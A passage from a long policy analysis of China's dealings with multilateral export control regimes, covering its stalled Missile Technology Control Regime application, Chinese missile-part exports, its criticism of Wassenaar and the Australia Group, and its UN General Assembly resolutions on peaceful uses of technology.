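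The arrangement broke down within a year. In September 2001 the United States sanctioned the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation over missile parts for Pakistan. China denied the transfer and argued that the pledge did not apply to contracts signed before November 2000, much as it would later defend its reactor sales. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Continue Missile Proliferation Talks* reports that Secretary of State Colin Powell wanted China to satisfy American concerns about those contracts and to create formal missile export controls.

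### The regulations of August 2002

The missile regulations and control list of August 2002 partly met Powell's second demand. Huang (2012), in *Bridging the gap*, describes how they work. A registered exporter applies to the commerce ministry, which has 45 days to review the application and may consult the foreign ministry and the military. Exports that could significantly affect national security go to the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission. Officials can also control unlisted goods, and can halt a sale if they see a risk of proliferation.

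Huang judged the rules relatively comprehensive and in some areas stricter than the regime's guidelines. The rules also put missile-related parts and technology on a published list, after China had insisted for years that its promises did not include the annex. Boucher was more cautious, saying in remarks carried by Outlook India that the "real measure" of China's control over missile exports would be how effectively it enforced such rules and whether problematic sales fell.

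### Whether a seat would have made a difference

American pressure and rewards narrowed China's missile trade between 1991 and 2002. In 1997, according to US officials, Washington also got China to agree to cancel its remaining shipments of C-801 and C-802 anti-ship missiles to Iran, even though the missiles' range was too short for the Missile Technology Control Regime to cover them. China had delivered about 150 of the 400 that Iran had ordered.

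These bargains were weak because China had made its promises to only one government. Medeiros argues that Chinese officials came to treat the promises as political commitments that depended on good relations with the United States, and especially on American restraint in arms sales to Taiwan. The M-11 delivery of 1992 fits this explanation well. Medeiros also links China's later help for Pakistan to the quarrels of 1999, but by his own account that help began to increase in late 1998. India's nuclear tests in May 1998, which he also mentions, may explain more of the increase.

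The United States also had to police the promises largely by itself, and it had reasons not to look too closely. A finding that China had shipped complete M-11s would have required heavier penalties than a finding that it had shipped only components. The government did not publicly confirm that Pakistan had the missiles until September 1999, in an intelligence report. In *Senate Hearing 105-841*, the committee's chairman accused the administration of "legal hijinks" to avoid sanctioning China and quoted President Clinton's remark that sanctions laws put "enormous pressure" on officials to "fudge" their evaluation of the facts.

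Membership would not necessarily have led China to interpret its commitments more broadly, since it interpreted its obligations just as narrowly as a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its narrow interpretations are therefore a weak argument for preferring membership to adherence.

Access to information is a better reason for membership. An outsider does not receive members' notices of refused licences, so a Chinese official could unknowingly approve a sale that several members had turned down. Friendly governments can pass on warnings privately, and Huang found that Chinese investigators often relied on intelligence from the United States, Britain or the European Union. But Huang also found two problems that access to refusal notices would not have fixed. Officials seemed unwilling to investigate large state-owned companies, and by 2012 China had publicised only four or five cases of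 penalties for export violations.

Yanping Chen argued in 1994 that China would have complied better if it had helped write the rules, and that the disputes over definitions arose because the regime's founders had left China out. Wolfsthal replied that several other countries had joined later and complied fully. The founders had based their range threshold on the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile, and their payload threshold on the estimated weight of a first nuclear weapon. Wolfsthal doubted that China's participation would have changed either figure. He thought the real disagreement was that Beijing did not consider missile exports especially dangerous.

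Later evidence supports Wolfsthal. By 2004 China had adopted much of the clubs' lists for nuclear, chemical and missile goods, yet Wolf told Congress that the "vast majority" of American sanctions cases against Chinese companies concerned missiles and chemicals. China's conduct therefore differed among the three fields despite the similar lists. The size of its chemical industry explains some of this difference, since China had about a third of the world's facilities declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. For missiles, China's doubts about the purpose of the rules are a more likely cause.

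### How closely the lists match today

By 2012 China's control lists resembled the clubs' lists in most fields. Huang found its list of military goods almost identical to Wassenaar's munitions list and its chemical controls in line with the Australia Group's. The main gap was in dual-use technology, where China covered only part of Wassenaar's list. Even so, Chinese officials told Huang privately that China had little to gain from joining Wassenaar, because its controls on conventional arms already more or less matched international arrangements. Successfully copying a club's controls can therefore weaken an outsider's interest in joining.

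China has since narrowed the gap. It passed a general export control law in 2020 and detailed dual-use regulations in 2024, and SIPRI reports that China's lists are now more detailed and closer to those of Wassenaar and the other clubs. The match is close, but neither Huang nor SIPRI counts how many entries agree. China has also added controls of its own, most notably on critical minerals, including some that other governments do not generally regard as dual-use.

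## The case for keeping China out, made over the missile regime

In 1998 the United States offered to support China's entry into the Missile Technology Control Regime, and China declined. When China asked to join six years later, it had missile export rules and a control list modelled on the regime's, but the United States opposed its entry, objecting that Chinese companies were still selling missile technology to Iran and other buyers. On this view, a club should judge a rival supplier by its exports rather than its laws, and keep it out until those exports change.

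### The application

China's foreign minister, Li Zhaoxing, wrote to the regime's chair in September 2003 that Beijing was "ready to positively consider membership". *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, an October 2004 article by Victor Zaborsky, describes the talks that followed. In Paris in February 2004, the two sides compared China's control list with the regime's, and in Beijing in June they discussed how China enforced its rules. In July, Vice Foreign Minister Zhang Yesui told a Chinese-American arms control conference that "we are willing to sign up".

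Anupam Srivastava, Zaborsky's colleague at the University of Georgia, says China formally applied in July 2004. Zaborsky wrote in October 2004 that China had not yet officially applied, but by 2005 he too referred to a formal application.

The United States sanctioned eight Chinese companies in the weeks before the members met to decide on China's entry. On 20 September it penalised Xinshidai, which marketed equipment for many of China's leading state-owned firms, for missile proliferation. Three days later it penalised seven more over unspecified deals with Iran. The seven included the arms maker NORINCO and China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which launched satellites for foreign customers. Unnamed American intelligence officials told the press that China had supplied missile technology to Iran earlier that year, while negotiating to join. China's foreign ministry called the sanctions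 "wrong practices". The State Department published little of its evidence, so outsiders could not check the claims.

The regime's 34 members met in Seoul from 6 to 8 October and did not reach a consensus on admitting China. "They're not there yet," an American official said, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China*. Ten other countries that wanted to join, including Romania and Kazakhstan, were not invited either.

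The members did not take up China's bid at their next plenary, in Madrid in September 2005. Srivastava's interviews with American and British officials give the best indication of where governments stood. Russia and Britain were readier than the United States to acknowledge China's progress, but the other members agreed that Beijing still had to do much more to block sensitive exports. The United States was still opposed when the members met in Copenhagen in October 2006, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Control Regime Focuses on Iran, NK*. The public record does not show any government pressing for China's immediate admission, but the meetings are closed and little is known about most members' positions.

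China's application has never formally ended. In April 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative still described it as under review. China would now also need India's consent. India joined the regime in June 2016, three days after Chinese opposition kept it out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, according to Madhyamam's *India formally joins Missile Technology Control Regime*.

### The argument for waiting

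An applicant can pass laws and make promises within a year or two, but other governments need much longer to see whether it enforces them. A club that admits a country on the strength of its laws therefore grants the benefits of membership before it knows whether the country enforces those laws. It cannot easily revoke the membership later, because a member can block any decision that requires consensus. Congress took a similar position in September 1999, when it declared that China should not join the missile regime until it met certain conditions.

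China's record in 2004 fitted this argument. Srivastava found China's missile control list virtually identical to the regime's, but the officials applying it took a very narrow view of which dual-use exports had military uses, especially when the buyer was in Iran. Zaborsky reported in SpaceNews in 2005 that the commerce ministry had seven employees to license all dual-use exports related to weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems. They made no checks after shipment. In 2004 China announced its first penalties for export violations, against two companies it did not name.

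Critics also expected Chinese membership to do harm. The 2015 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* lists their fears that membership would exempt China from certain sanctions, give it access to intelligence, loosen controls on missile-related exports to China, and let it obstruct decisions.

The first fear had a basis, because American sanctions law exempts members, but the exemption is limited. Zaborsky pointed out that the United States could still penalise companies in member states for breaking the regime's rules. In August 2006 it sanctioned two Russian companies, the state arms exporter Rosoboronexport and the aircraft maker Sukhoi, over shipments to Iran, although Russia had belonged to the regime for 11 years.

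Sharing intelligence with China was a more serious worry. Members tell each other about suspicious shipments and front companies, and some of the suspected Chinese suppliers belonged to the state. CIA director George Tenet told a Senate committee in 2002 that Chinese firms sometimes acted on their own but that the government condoned some of their activities. Officials who condoned a sale could use shared information to warn the seller. The United States already took some of this risk, however, by giving Chinese investigators intelligence about particular cases.

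The fear about technology came from an episode in the mid-1990s, when three failed Chinese launches destroyed satellites built by the American companies Hughes and Loral. The companies then gave China information about rocket design without the required licences. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that any valuable information would probably reach China's ballistic missile programme, because the same ministry and state corporation ran both the missile and space launch programmes. Critics expected membership to make such transfers easier.

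Other countries' experience suggests that this fear was exaggerated. Brazil joined the regime hoping for space technology, but the United States pressed it to curb its rocket programme. In 1998 the State Department suspended Sea Launch, a commercial venture between companies from four member states, for about two months. It also fined Boeing, the lead investor, $10 million for allegedly transferring technology to its Russian and Ukrainian partners without following export rules. If China had joined, the United States could have kept restricting exports to it too.

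Critics who feared that China might obstruct the regime cited talks on arms control in the Middle East in the early 1990s. China refused to let the talks cover missiles, then walked out after the United States decided to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan. A similar quarrel inside the regime could have stopped members from updating their control list.

### What China hoped to gain

Zaborsky thought that China mainly wanted to launch American satellites again. A 1995 agreement had allowed it to put 15 of them into high orbit by the end of 2001, but the agreement expired and new sanctions then blocked satellite exports. China also hoped to join the International Space Station, and it might have asked for recognition as a market economy, which would have helped its exporters fight anti-dumping duties. Joining the missile regime would also have supported its claim to be a responsible power. These motives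 are an outsider's inference, and Zaborsky warned that China might get much less than it expected.

Critics thought the members had leverage because of what China hoped to gain from admission. But their strategy had a weakness, because the United States, not the regime, controlled the satellite licences. Chinese companies mainly wanted the launches, so admission alone would have been worth little to them.

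### Why missiles were harder than reactors

In 2004 the United States backed China's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group but opposed its entry into the missile regime. One reason was that China had more missile customers to lose than nuclear ones. John Wolf had assured Congress that protecting nuclear customers was "not an issue for China". Nobody could plausibly say the same about missiles, since Chinese companies had supplied Pakistan, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Even Zaborsky, who favoured admission, expected China to look for loopholes if the regime's rules threatened lucrative deals. Wolf's assurance later proved wrong, so the difference between the two fields was smaller than it looked at the time.

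American interests also differed between nuclear and missile technology. The United States wanted to sell reactors to China, and the treaty system already recognised China as a nuclear weapon state. But the United States regarded China's missiles as a growing threat to its own territory. In June 2005 China tested a submarine-launched missile with a range of up to 6,000 miles, and Zaborsky listed the test among the reasons the United States was reluctant to share technology.

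Chinese officials linked missile exports to American support for Taiwan. Kan (2009), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, an earlier edition of the congressional study, gives examples. At a 1998 summit in Beijing, the Clinton administration reportedly considered a Chinese request to promise not to sell missile defences to Taiwan in return for an end to Chinese missile sales to Iran, but the two sides did not agree. In July 2000 China reportedly warned the visiting American defence secretary that it would continue missile proliferation if Taiwan received such defences. In 2002 a Chinese foreign ministry official said that American arms sales to Taiwan were "also a kind of proliferation".

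If Beijing saw missile exports as a way to put pressure on Washington, neither admitting China to the regime nor excluding it would have removed its reason for keeping that option. Some of the exports were useful to China because of its quarrel with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan, which Washington was not prepared to stop.

### The reply that exclusion removes the incentive

Zaborsky agreed with the critics that China's missile exports were irresponsible and its enforcement weak, but argued that these were reasons to bring China in. The regime existed to restrain exporters, and several of the other applicants, such as Malta and Cyprus, had nothing to export. Leaving out a major exporter would only encourage it to keep selling.

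Zaborsky's argument depended on Chinese companies having American business to lose. Between 2001 and October 2006, the United States imposed 50 sanctions over Iran on just 25 Chinese companies and other entities, so many of them had evidently carried on after the first penalty. Zaborsky thought this was because most sanctioned firms did no business with Americans. He argued that joint space projects would give them contracts that sanctions could take away. He also wanted the United States to train and equip Chinese customs officers.

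Srivastava was less optimistic about China's motives and called its compliance "bargain-embedded", meaning that China kept its commitments narrowly and in return for particular benefits. But Srivastava, too, wanted Western governments to show Beijing that stronger controls would help China's economic plans, because foreign companies would be more willing to bring advanced technology to a country that protected it.

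Zaborsky supported admitting China to the missile regime, pointing out that the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had no regrets after China's first 16 months in that group. This evidence no longer held after the 2010 dispute over new reactors for Pakistan.

Yet some of China's sternest critics favoured its entry into the missile regime. In 2004 Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, an American research group, asked what the point was of having China in the nuclear group if it could still supply Pakistan. The Wisconsin Project later told a congressional commission, in testimony published on its website Iran Watch, that the United States should press China to join the missile regime and fully adhere to it. It also called for more sanctions, so its position does not fully match either side's.

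### Chinese exports since 2005

The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) reports that, according to American officials, China's government has stopped transferring complete missiles but Chinese companies have kept selling parts and materials. China had largely given up selling complete missiles before it applied to the regime, so exclusion did not cause this restraint. Exclusion also did not lead China to abandon it, though Zaborsky's warning about backsliding might have suggested otherwise.

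The one possible exception is a sale to Saudi Arabia, which reportedly received Chinese DF-21 missiles in 2007. The DF-21 is a medium-range missile with a nuclear version, and Chinese companies could not have delivered it without the state's involvement. China has not confirmed the sale.

China's sales of armed drones are a clearer problem. The Wisconsin Project reported that Chinese state-owned companies had sold drones and the means to produce them to Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and that the drones may have met or come close to the threshold for the regime's strictest controls. China's pledge of November 2000 covered only ballistic missiles, so membership would have given other governments firmer grounds to object to these sales.

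State-owned companies have also supplied missile parts. Wuhan Sanjiang, which belongs to China's largest missile maker, exported six heavy lumber trucks to North Korea in 2011, and the North Koreans turned them into missile launchers. The company later sold Iran's military electronics industry more than $1 million worth of navigation equipment and sensors. The United States sanctioned it in 2017 and 2020.

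Private traders now do most of this business. The best known is Karl Lee, also called Li Fangwei, who began selling gyroscopes, special alloys and graphite to Iranian missile developers from the Chinese port of Dalian in the late 2000s. The State Department sanctioned Lee 12 times between 2010 and 2019, and American prosecutors indicted him twice. The department concluded in 2019 that his goods had made Iran's missiles more accurate, longer-ranged and deadlier. The Wisconsin Project found no sign that China had pressed him to stop. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that a government's failure to act for 20 years becomes a choice over time.

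The United States has continued to penalise Chinese suppliers. The table's first row comes from Defense News' *US hits Chinese defense companies with sanctions* (2022), the last from Al-Monitor's *US sanctions 10 over allegedly procuring weapons for Iran* (2026), and the rest from the Congressional Research Service's list.

| Date | Suppliers penalised | American allegation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Three Chinese companies | Unspecified missile proliferation |
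| June 2023 | Several Chinese entities | Items for Iran's ballistic missiles |
| October 2023 | Three entities in China | Items for Pakistan's ballistic missiles |
| April 2024 | Three entities in China | Items for Pakistan's ballistic missiles |
| September 2024 | One Chinese entity | Equipment for Pakistan to test large rocket motors |
| February 2025 | Six entities in China | Key components for Iran's missile programmes |
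| April 2025 | Five entities in China | Propellant ingredients for Iran's Revolutionary Guards |
| May 2025 | Six entities in China and four Chinese individuals | Help for Iran to make missile materials itself |
| September 2026 | Ten people and entities, some in China and Hong Kong | Weapons and components for Iran's defence ministry |

These sanctions reflect what American officials believed and chose to punish, so their number is a poor measure of the volume of trade. Iranian customs records, which are more direct evidence, show about 1,300 air shipments of dual-use drone and missile components from China to Iran's defence ministry in the first half of 2026, during Iran's war with the United States. The Wall Street Journal obtained the records, and The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year* summarised its report. The goods included motors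 and GPS devices. Many such products are too ordinary to appear on a control list, so a government can stop them only with catch-all controls against suspicious buyers.

### How well each side's argument has held up

The trade in parts continued while China was outside the regime, as Zaborsky had predicted. But sanctions influenced some large state-owned companies. By 2006 several had begun asking for American training in export controls, and NORINCO and Great Wall had set up internal compliance programmes. The United States lifted its sanctions on Great Wall in 2008. These companies had foreign business to protect, which supports Zaborsky's point about giving exporters something to lose, although they changed without China joining the regime. Even so, in 2011 NORINCO and two other state-owned companies tried to sell Libya $200 million worth of arms despite a United Nations embargo.

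The prospect of membership became a weaker incentive over time. An applicant will change its conduct to enter a club only if it still wants to join and believes it can. American officials asked for better enforcement and fewer sales, but they did not say publicly how much improvement would be enough. In the nuclear negotiations of the 1990s, by contrast, the United States had named specific steps and a specific reward. By November 2025, China's arms control white paper no longer mentioned its application to the missile regime.

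Nobody knows how China would have behaved as a member of the missile regime. Its conduct in the Nuclear Suppliers Group is the nearest comparison, and it gives little reason to think membership would have stopped the private trade. Between 2005 and 2012, after China had joined that group, the Chinese businessman Sihai Cheng supplied thousands of items to an Iranian company involved in enriching uranium, including hundreds of American-made pressure sensors, which centrifuges need. China took no action against him. British police arrested him in London in 2014, and an American court later sentenced him to nine years in prison.

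One case cannot show how much more nuclear trade there would have been if China had stayed outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If China had joined the missile regime, other members could at least have asked Beijing about Karl Lee, a private trader in Dalian, at every plenary. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group got vague answers when they asked about the Pakistani reactors in 2010, but those reactors were a state project for a close ally. Beijing had less reason to protect Lee.

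## Beijing's case against the clubs, and against Wassenaar above all

American officials opposed China's entry into the missile regime because of what Chinese companies were selling, but Beijing criticizes the clubs themselves. In its view, a small group of suppliers writes rules for everyone else's trade, keeps useful technology from developing countries, and increasingly serves an American effort to contain China.

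### What Beijing accepts and what it rejects

China made this case at length in an April 2022 submission to the United Nations, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses*. The ministry agreed that states should prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction and have a sovereign right to control exports. It said the four main clubs "play important roles" in this work and that many countries, including China, draw on their control lists.

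The ministry's objection starts from the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which restrict weapons but also recognise a right to use the same science for peaceful purposes and encourage the parties to cooperate in doing so. The clubs are not part of these treaties. Their members decide which goods need a licence, and the buyers affected in developing countries have no say. The ministry wanted exporters, importers and users to settle such questions together.

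This is a fair complaint for many countries. The Australia Group admits only states that make, export or tranship the goods it controls, so a country that merely buys them cannot get a vote, however well it behaves. China, by contrast, exports many of the goods the clubs control, has had a vote in the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004, and opposed India's entry there in 2016.

Many of the ministry's complaints were also about American policy rather than the clubs. It objected to company blacklists, sanctions that reach foreign firms, visa refusals for researchers, and pressure on other governments to stop selling semiconductor technology to China, none of which the clubs require. The clubs do expect members to have catch-all controls on unlisted goods, and the ministry said "certain countries" abused these controls. But China had put a similar power into its own missile export rules in 2002,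 so its objection is to how widely others use it.

### The embargo that came before Wassenaar

Chinese officials direct the charge of containment at Wassenaar more than at the other clubs, partly because it succeeded CoCom. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran CoCom as an informal "gentlemen's agreement", because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against communist countries. Their officials met in Paris to negotiate lists of banned technology, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for today's controls on China.

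China was a target from early on. A related body called ChinCom handled the embargo against it. For several years in the 1950s, after China had fought American forces in Korea, ChinCom's embargo list was longer than the one for the Soviet Union.

CoCom probably slowed its targets down, but some restricted technology still reached them. Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had helped give the United States a lead of about two to five years over the Soviets. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers. Investigators found that the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg had sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery, against CoCom's rules. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet economy's inability to absorb and spread technology did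 more than the embargo to keep the country behind.

### Neutral rules and national decisions

Wassenaar's founders dropped CoCom's most objectionable features. They named no target countries and admitted Russia. CoCom's members needed one another's consent to sell listed goods to the communist bloc, but a Wassenaar member cannot block another's sale. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes Wassenaar as essentially a forum for exchanging information and notes that China is neither a member nor an agreed target.

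Wassenaar is still easier to accuse of containment than the other clubs, for two reasons. Its list covers more of the ordinary high technology that China needs for industrial growth. It also has no underlying treaty like those on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States may lawfully buy tanks and fighter aircraft, so members have to judge whose purchases would be "destabilising". A government that regards China as a military threat can apply that standard to China without breaking any rule.

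In 2000 Wassenaar's members disagreed about whether China was a threat. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a US Senate hearing that April that some members did not consider China a target and wanted it to join. He said that the most advanced economies in Wassenaar saw China as "an important market, not a threat", and had told Washington they would serve it. Reinsch thought that China would have to make progress on international norms for non-proliferation and arms sales before it could join, and was "not there yet". Fred Thompson, a Republican senator, agreed that the allies were divided over China. The South China Morning Post's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), an article for the club's 30th anniversary, recounts the exchange.

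This testimony is evidence against the idea that Wassenaar began as a renamed anti-Chinese embargo, because Washington, the member most worried about China, could not make the others refuse sales.

A later case fits Beijing's account better. In 2018 China's largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine from the Dutch company ASML. These machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips and are on Wassenaar's dual-use list, so ASML needed a Dutch export licence. Reuters reported in 2020 that the US government had campaigned to stop the Netherlands from granting one. ASML never delivered the machine.

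Wassenaar's list gave the Dutch government a standard reason to require a licence, but did not oblige it to refuse one. The pressure to refuse came directly from Washington. Chinese membership would have made little difference, because it would have given China a say in future listings but no right to the machine.

### The charge of a "new CoCom"

By 2022 China's foreign ministry was accusing "certain countries" of trying to turn the existing clubs into a new CoCom, and of forming "small cliques" with allies to spread their own restrictions. It asked the clubs' other members to stay "on high alert". The ministry's *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024) repeated the charge against a single unnamed country, which it claimed had "openly expressed its intention" to rebuild CoCom.

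Americans had made proposals of this kind. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Emily Weinstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology urged a US congressional commission to support a fifth regime that would use export controls for "objectives beyond nonproliferation". Others wanted to turn Wassenaar into a treaty that explicitly targeted China and Russia.

The US government instead tightened its own controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and negotiated with a few allies, mainly Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make the equipment China needs. Under the second Trump administration, American officials also asked both governments to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron staff from servicing machines in Chinese factories.

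The ministry's charge is therefore more accurate about American policy than about the clubs. The coalition that most resembles CoCom works outside Wassenaar, and Russia's veto would make it very hard to turn Wassenaar against China. American officials say they are keeping technology from the Chinese military, which has a policy of drawing on civilian industry. But they have also spoken of using export controls to stay ahead of other countries in key technologies, as SIPRI (2024) points out. That aim makes it harder to dismiss Beijing's talk of containment as propaganda.

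### Five rounds of talks and an application nobody can find

For several years China held talks with Wassenaar, much as it did with the missile regime. *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (2010), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records five rounds, in April 2004, May 2005, June 2006, December 2007 and November 2008. The two sides discussed control principles, lists and good practice in licensing conventional arms and dual-use goods. A diplomatic source in Vienna, where Wassenaar has its secretariat, told the South China Morning Post that China has since taken part in regular briefings.

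The same source said that China had "never actually applied for membership". Four months later, in June 2026, SIPRI suggested that members might review China's "pending applications" to Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the missile regime. The two statements contradict each other about Wassenaar.

The Vienna source is anonymous but better placed to know, and its account matches China's official papers, which mention an application only to the missile regime. SIPRI wrote more loosely in April 2026 that China had "sought membership" of the other clubs.

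The accounts may disagree because China approached members informally. Pan (2018), in *Looking In and Looking Out*, concluded that China was willing to join Wassenaar at various times, but that members did not accept it because it could not meet the requirements. In a club that admits members by consensus, a government can ask privately whether its application would succeed and drop the idea if the answer is no. China could then feel rejected without ever having applied. No published record confirms that this happened, but it would reconcile Pan's account with the Vienna source's.

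Pan found that repeated failure frustrated China and that its interest faded. China also saw less to gain from membership as its own industry advanced. Others put more weight on the missile regime. According to the South China Morning Post, the peacebuilding organisation Saferworld reported in 2015 that Chinese policy elites thought China was unlikely to apply to Wassenaar until the missile regime had admitted it. The newspaper also suggests that the United States and Japan might now oppose China's entry because Beijing would treat it as a political victory.

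Pan considered the argument that Western powers use Wassenaar to keep high technology from China, but also cited China's arms exports and its unfinished export control system. Pan still favoured admitting China, because a club meant to control sensitive goods works less well without one of their main suppliers.

### The Australia Group and the chemical weapons treaty

China's objection to the Australia Group rests more on law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, subjects its parties to international inspection, and has its own lists of chemicals with rules for trading them. Chinese diplomats and many developing countries have argued that a second list, run by only some of the parties, is unnecessary where it overlaps with the convention and improper where it goes further.

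Critics of the Australia Group rely on Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which parties must not maintain restrictions on peaceful trade in chemicals that are incompatible with their obligations under the convention. The Australia Group's list does go further than the convention's lists, since it includes chemicals they leave out, as well as equipment such as reaction vessels. A chemical company's purchases from Germany or Japan can therefore still require an export licence, even if its country has accepted every inspection under the convention.

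The group's members answer by citing Article I, which forbids a party to help anyone make chemical weapons in any way. A government that never checks exports of an ingredient cannot be sure it is complying. Article XI bars only "incompatible" restrictions, and the parties have never agreed on which those are, so it does not settle the matter.

China's conduct weakens its claim that the Australia Group's list is improper. It began controlling dual-use chemicals from that list in 1998, a year after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. China now presses the group's members to honour their promises rather than to disband. The foreign ministry's 2022 and 2024 papers did not accuse the group of breaking the convention, but quoted its assurance that its guidelines are not meant to impede chemical or biological trade. In October 2025 the ministry again called on countries to implement Article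 XI of the convention.

### The campaign at the United Nations

China's preferred forum for these arguments is the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote and the clubs' members are a minority. The Assembly first adopted a Chinese resolution on "peaceful uses" on 24 December 2021, with 78 votes in favour. It adopted a second on 7 December 2022, with 94 in favour. A third passed on 2 December 2024 with 105 in favour, and the Assembly's official record shows 53 against and 24 abstentions. These resolutions are recommendations, so they do not require any government to change its export controls.

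China came closest to proposing an alternative to the clubs in 2022. In its April submission, the foreign ministry suggested exploring a "new global regime" under the General Assembly, open to all states. The regime would coordinate policy, match countries that need technology with those that can offer help, and manage a voluntary fund. It would also host discussions on "universally applicable export control rules and control lists."

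This proposal fell far short of creating a rival club. China named no founding members and offered no draft list, and in the same paper it asked the existing clubs to admit all interested and eligible countries. A universal body would also have had a problem the clubs avoid, because buyers would help decide what sellers should withhold from them. But if such a body had agreed on a list, governments would have had an official alternative to the club lists that most of them now copy.

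China did not pursue the idea in its 2024 working paper. The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, described the problem more harshly than its 2022 predecessor but made milder requests of the clubs, as the table shows. The comparison with 2022 comes from SIPRI and China's working paper.

| Subject | 2022 resolution | 2024 resolution |
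|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on exports | "Undue restrictions" persist | Restrictions are "undue and increasing" and include "unilateral coercive measures" |
| How the clubs should change | Be transparent and "open to participation by all states" | Be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates" |
| Next steps | Continue dialogue | Continue dialogue and explore options such as "guiding principles as appropriate" |

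The phrase about mandates lets the clubs keep their entry criteria. The change also suited China, which could hardly demand open admission everywhere while opposing India's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Some governments objected more to the 2024 resolution's complaint about "undue and increasing restrictions" than to the rest of the text. When a General Assembly committee voted separately on that paragraph, 87 states voted to keep it and 53 voted against, according to the committee's report. A month later, 105 states voted for the whole resolution in the full Assembly. Attendance differed between the two votes, so the gap is only a rough guide to the difference in support.

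The rise from 94 to 105 votes came mostly from states that had previously abstained or not voted. Only Liberia and Nauru switched from voting against. Brazil's new support mattered more, because it had just chaired both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime. Argentina, which belongs to all four clubs, went from abstaining to voting against. Russia, South Africa and Kazakhstan each belong to at least one club but have supported every resolution, while India and Mexico have abstained.

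These votes show that China's complaint appeals to many countries, but not that those countries would follow China into another organisation. Developing countries made the same complaint long before China took it to the Assembly. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states, has protested against undue restrictions at every summit since 1998. SIPRI thinks that supporters may object less to the clubs than to the national export controls and sanctions of the United States, the European Union and other Western states. Many governments that voted with China or abstained also use the clubs' lists in their own laws.

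### The Western reply

Western governments answer that the clubs help non-members too. Any country can use the published lists and guidelines, and exporters are more willing to sell sensitive goods to a country with sound export controls. The weapons treaties also recognize a right to peaceful technology only with conditions. None of them obliges a state to supply a particular item, and the nuclear treaty makes supply conditional on inspections.

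Some Western governments add that export controls do no measurable harm to development. They cite studies that found that countries that adopted controls also traded more high-technology and dual-use goods. These studies are weak evidence about the effect of controls, because countries with advanced industries have more reason to adopt them.

The two sides also disagree about the scale of the restrictions. According to China's 2024 working paper, "a certain country" claims that export controls affect less than one percent of world trade and that it refuses only a single-digit percentage of licence applications. The ministry replied that this one percent contains the most advanced equipment, and that most refused applications come from developing countries. The ministry is right that a small share of trade can matter a great deal, as the lithography machine showed. But it gave no figures for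 who is refused, and refusals would not include buyers who never apply. SIPRI reports that supply restrictions are one obstacle among many to technology transfer, and that sanctions often matter more than export controls.

In the 2024 debates some states also said, more or less openly, that the resolution came from China's anger at Western restrictions on its trade. That is probably true, but it does not answer the same complaint from developing countries, which have their own reasons for making it. The clubs' representatives have taken those countries more seriously. Recent chairs of the Nuclear Suppliers Group from Argentina, Brazil and South Africa have all spoken of balancing security against development.

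### Since 2024

SIPRI found few if any signs that the first three resolutions had disrupted the clubs' practical work. China kept helping to revise the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists and guidelines, and its November 2025 white paper on arms control stressed this role and its contacts with the other clubs. SIPRI reads the white paper as recognition that the clubs play an essential part in setting global standards. China also used the paper to repeat its complaints about countries that stretch the idea of national security. It had combined praise and criticism similarly in 2022, so this was hardly a new position. China's complaints conflict more with its own export controls, which it has used to pressure other countries, than with its praise for the clubs.

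China took a fourth resolution to the General Assembly in 2026. The disarmament committee approved it at the end of October, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), and the full Assembly adopted it on 4 December, Beijing time. The foreign ministry said the vote in favour was high, but *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (Wan and Cao, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gave no count.

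The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, linked the resolution to artificial intelligence, saying that AI and other new technologies were advancing quickly while the gap between rich and poor countries widened. He also condemned attempts to build a "technology iron curtain". A year earlier, in October 2025, the ministry had argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for preventing the misuse of emerging technologies, including military AI, and had warned against "discriminatory and exclusive standards". China is already applying its old case against the export control clubs to AI.

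## Why China joined one club and not the others

China's government has called the export control clubs discriminatory for decades, yet it joined the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group and stayed outside the other three. It made the same complaint about all of them, so the complaint cannot explain the difference. Researchers have proposed four possible explanations: pressure and rewards from Washington, China's alternatives to cooperating, the way taking part affected Chinese officials, and the preferences of existing members.

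Scholars have not agreed on why China joined one export control club and not the others. Hall (2026), in *Explaining China's International Behaviour*, found nothing close to a consensus even about China's foreign behaviour in general. Scholars disagree about how far China acts as a single unit and how much it differs from other states.

### Pressure and payment from Washington

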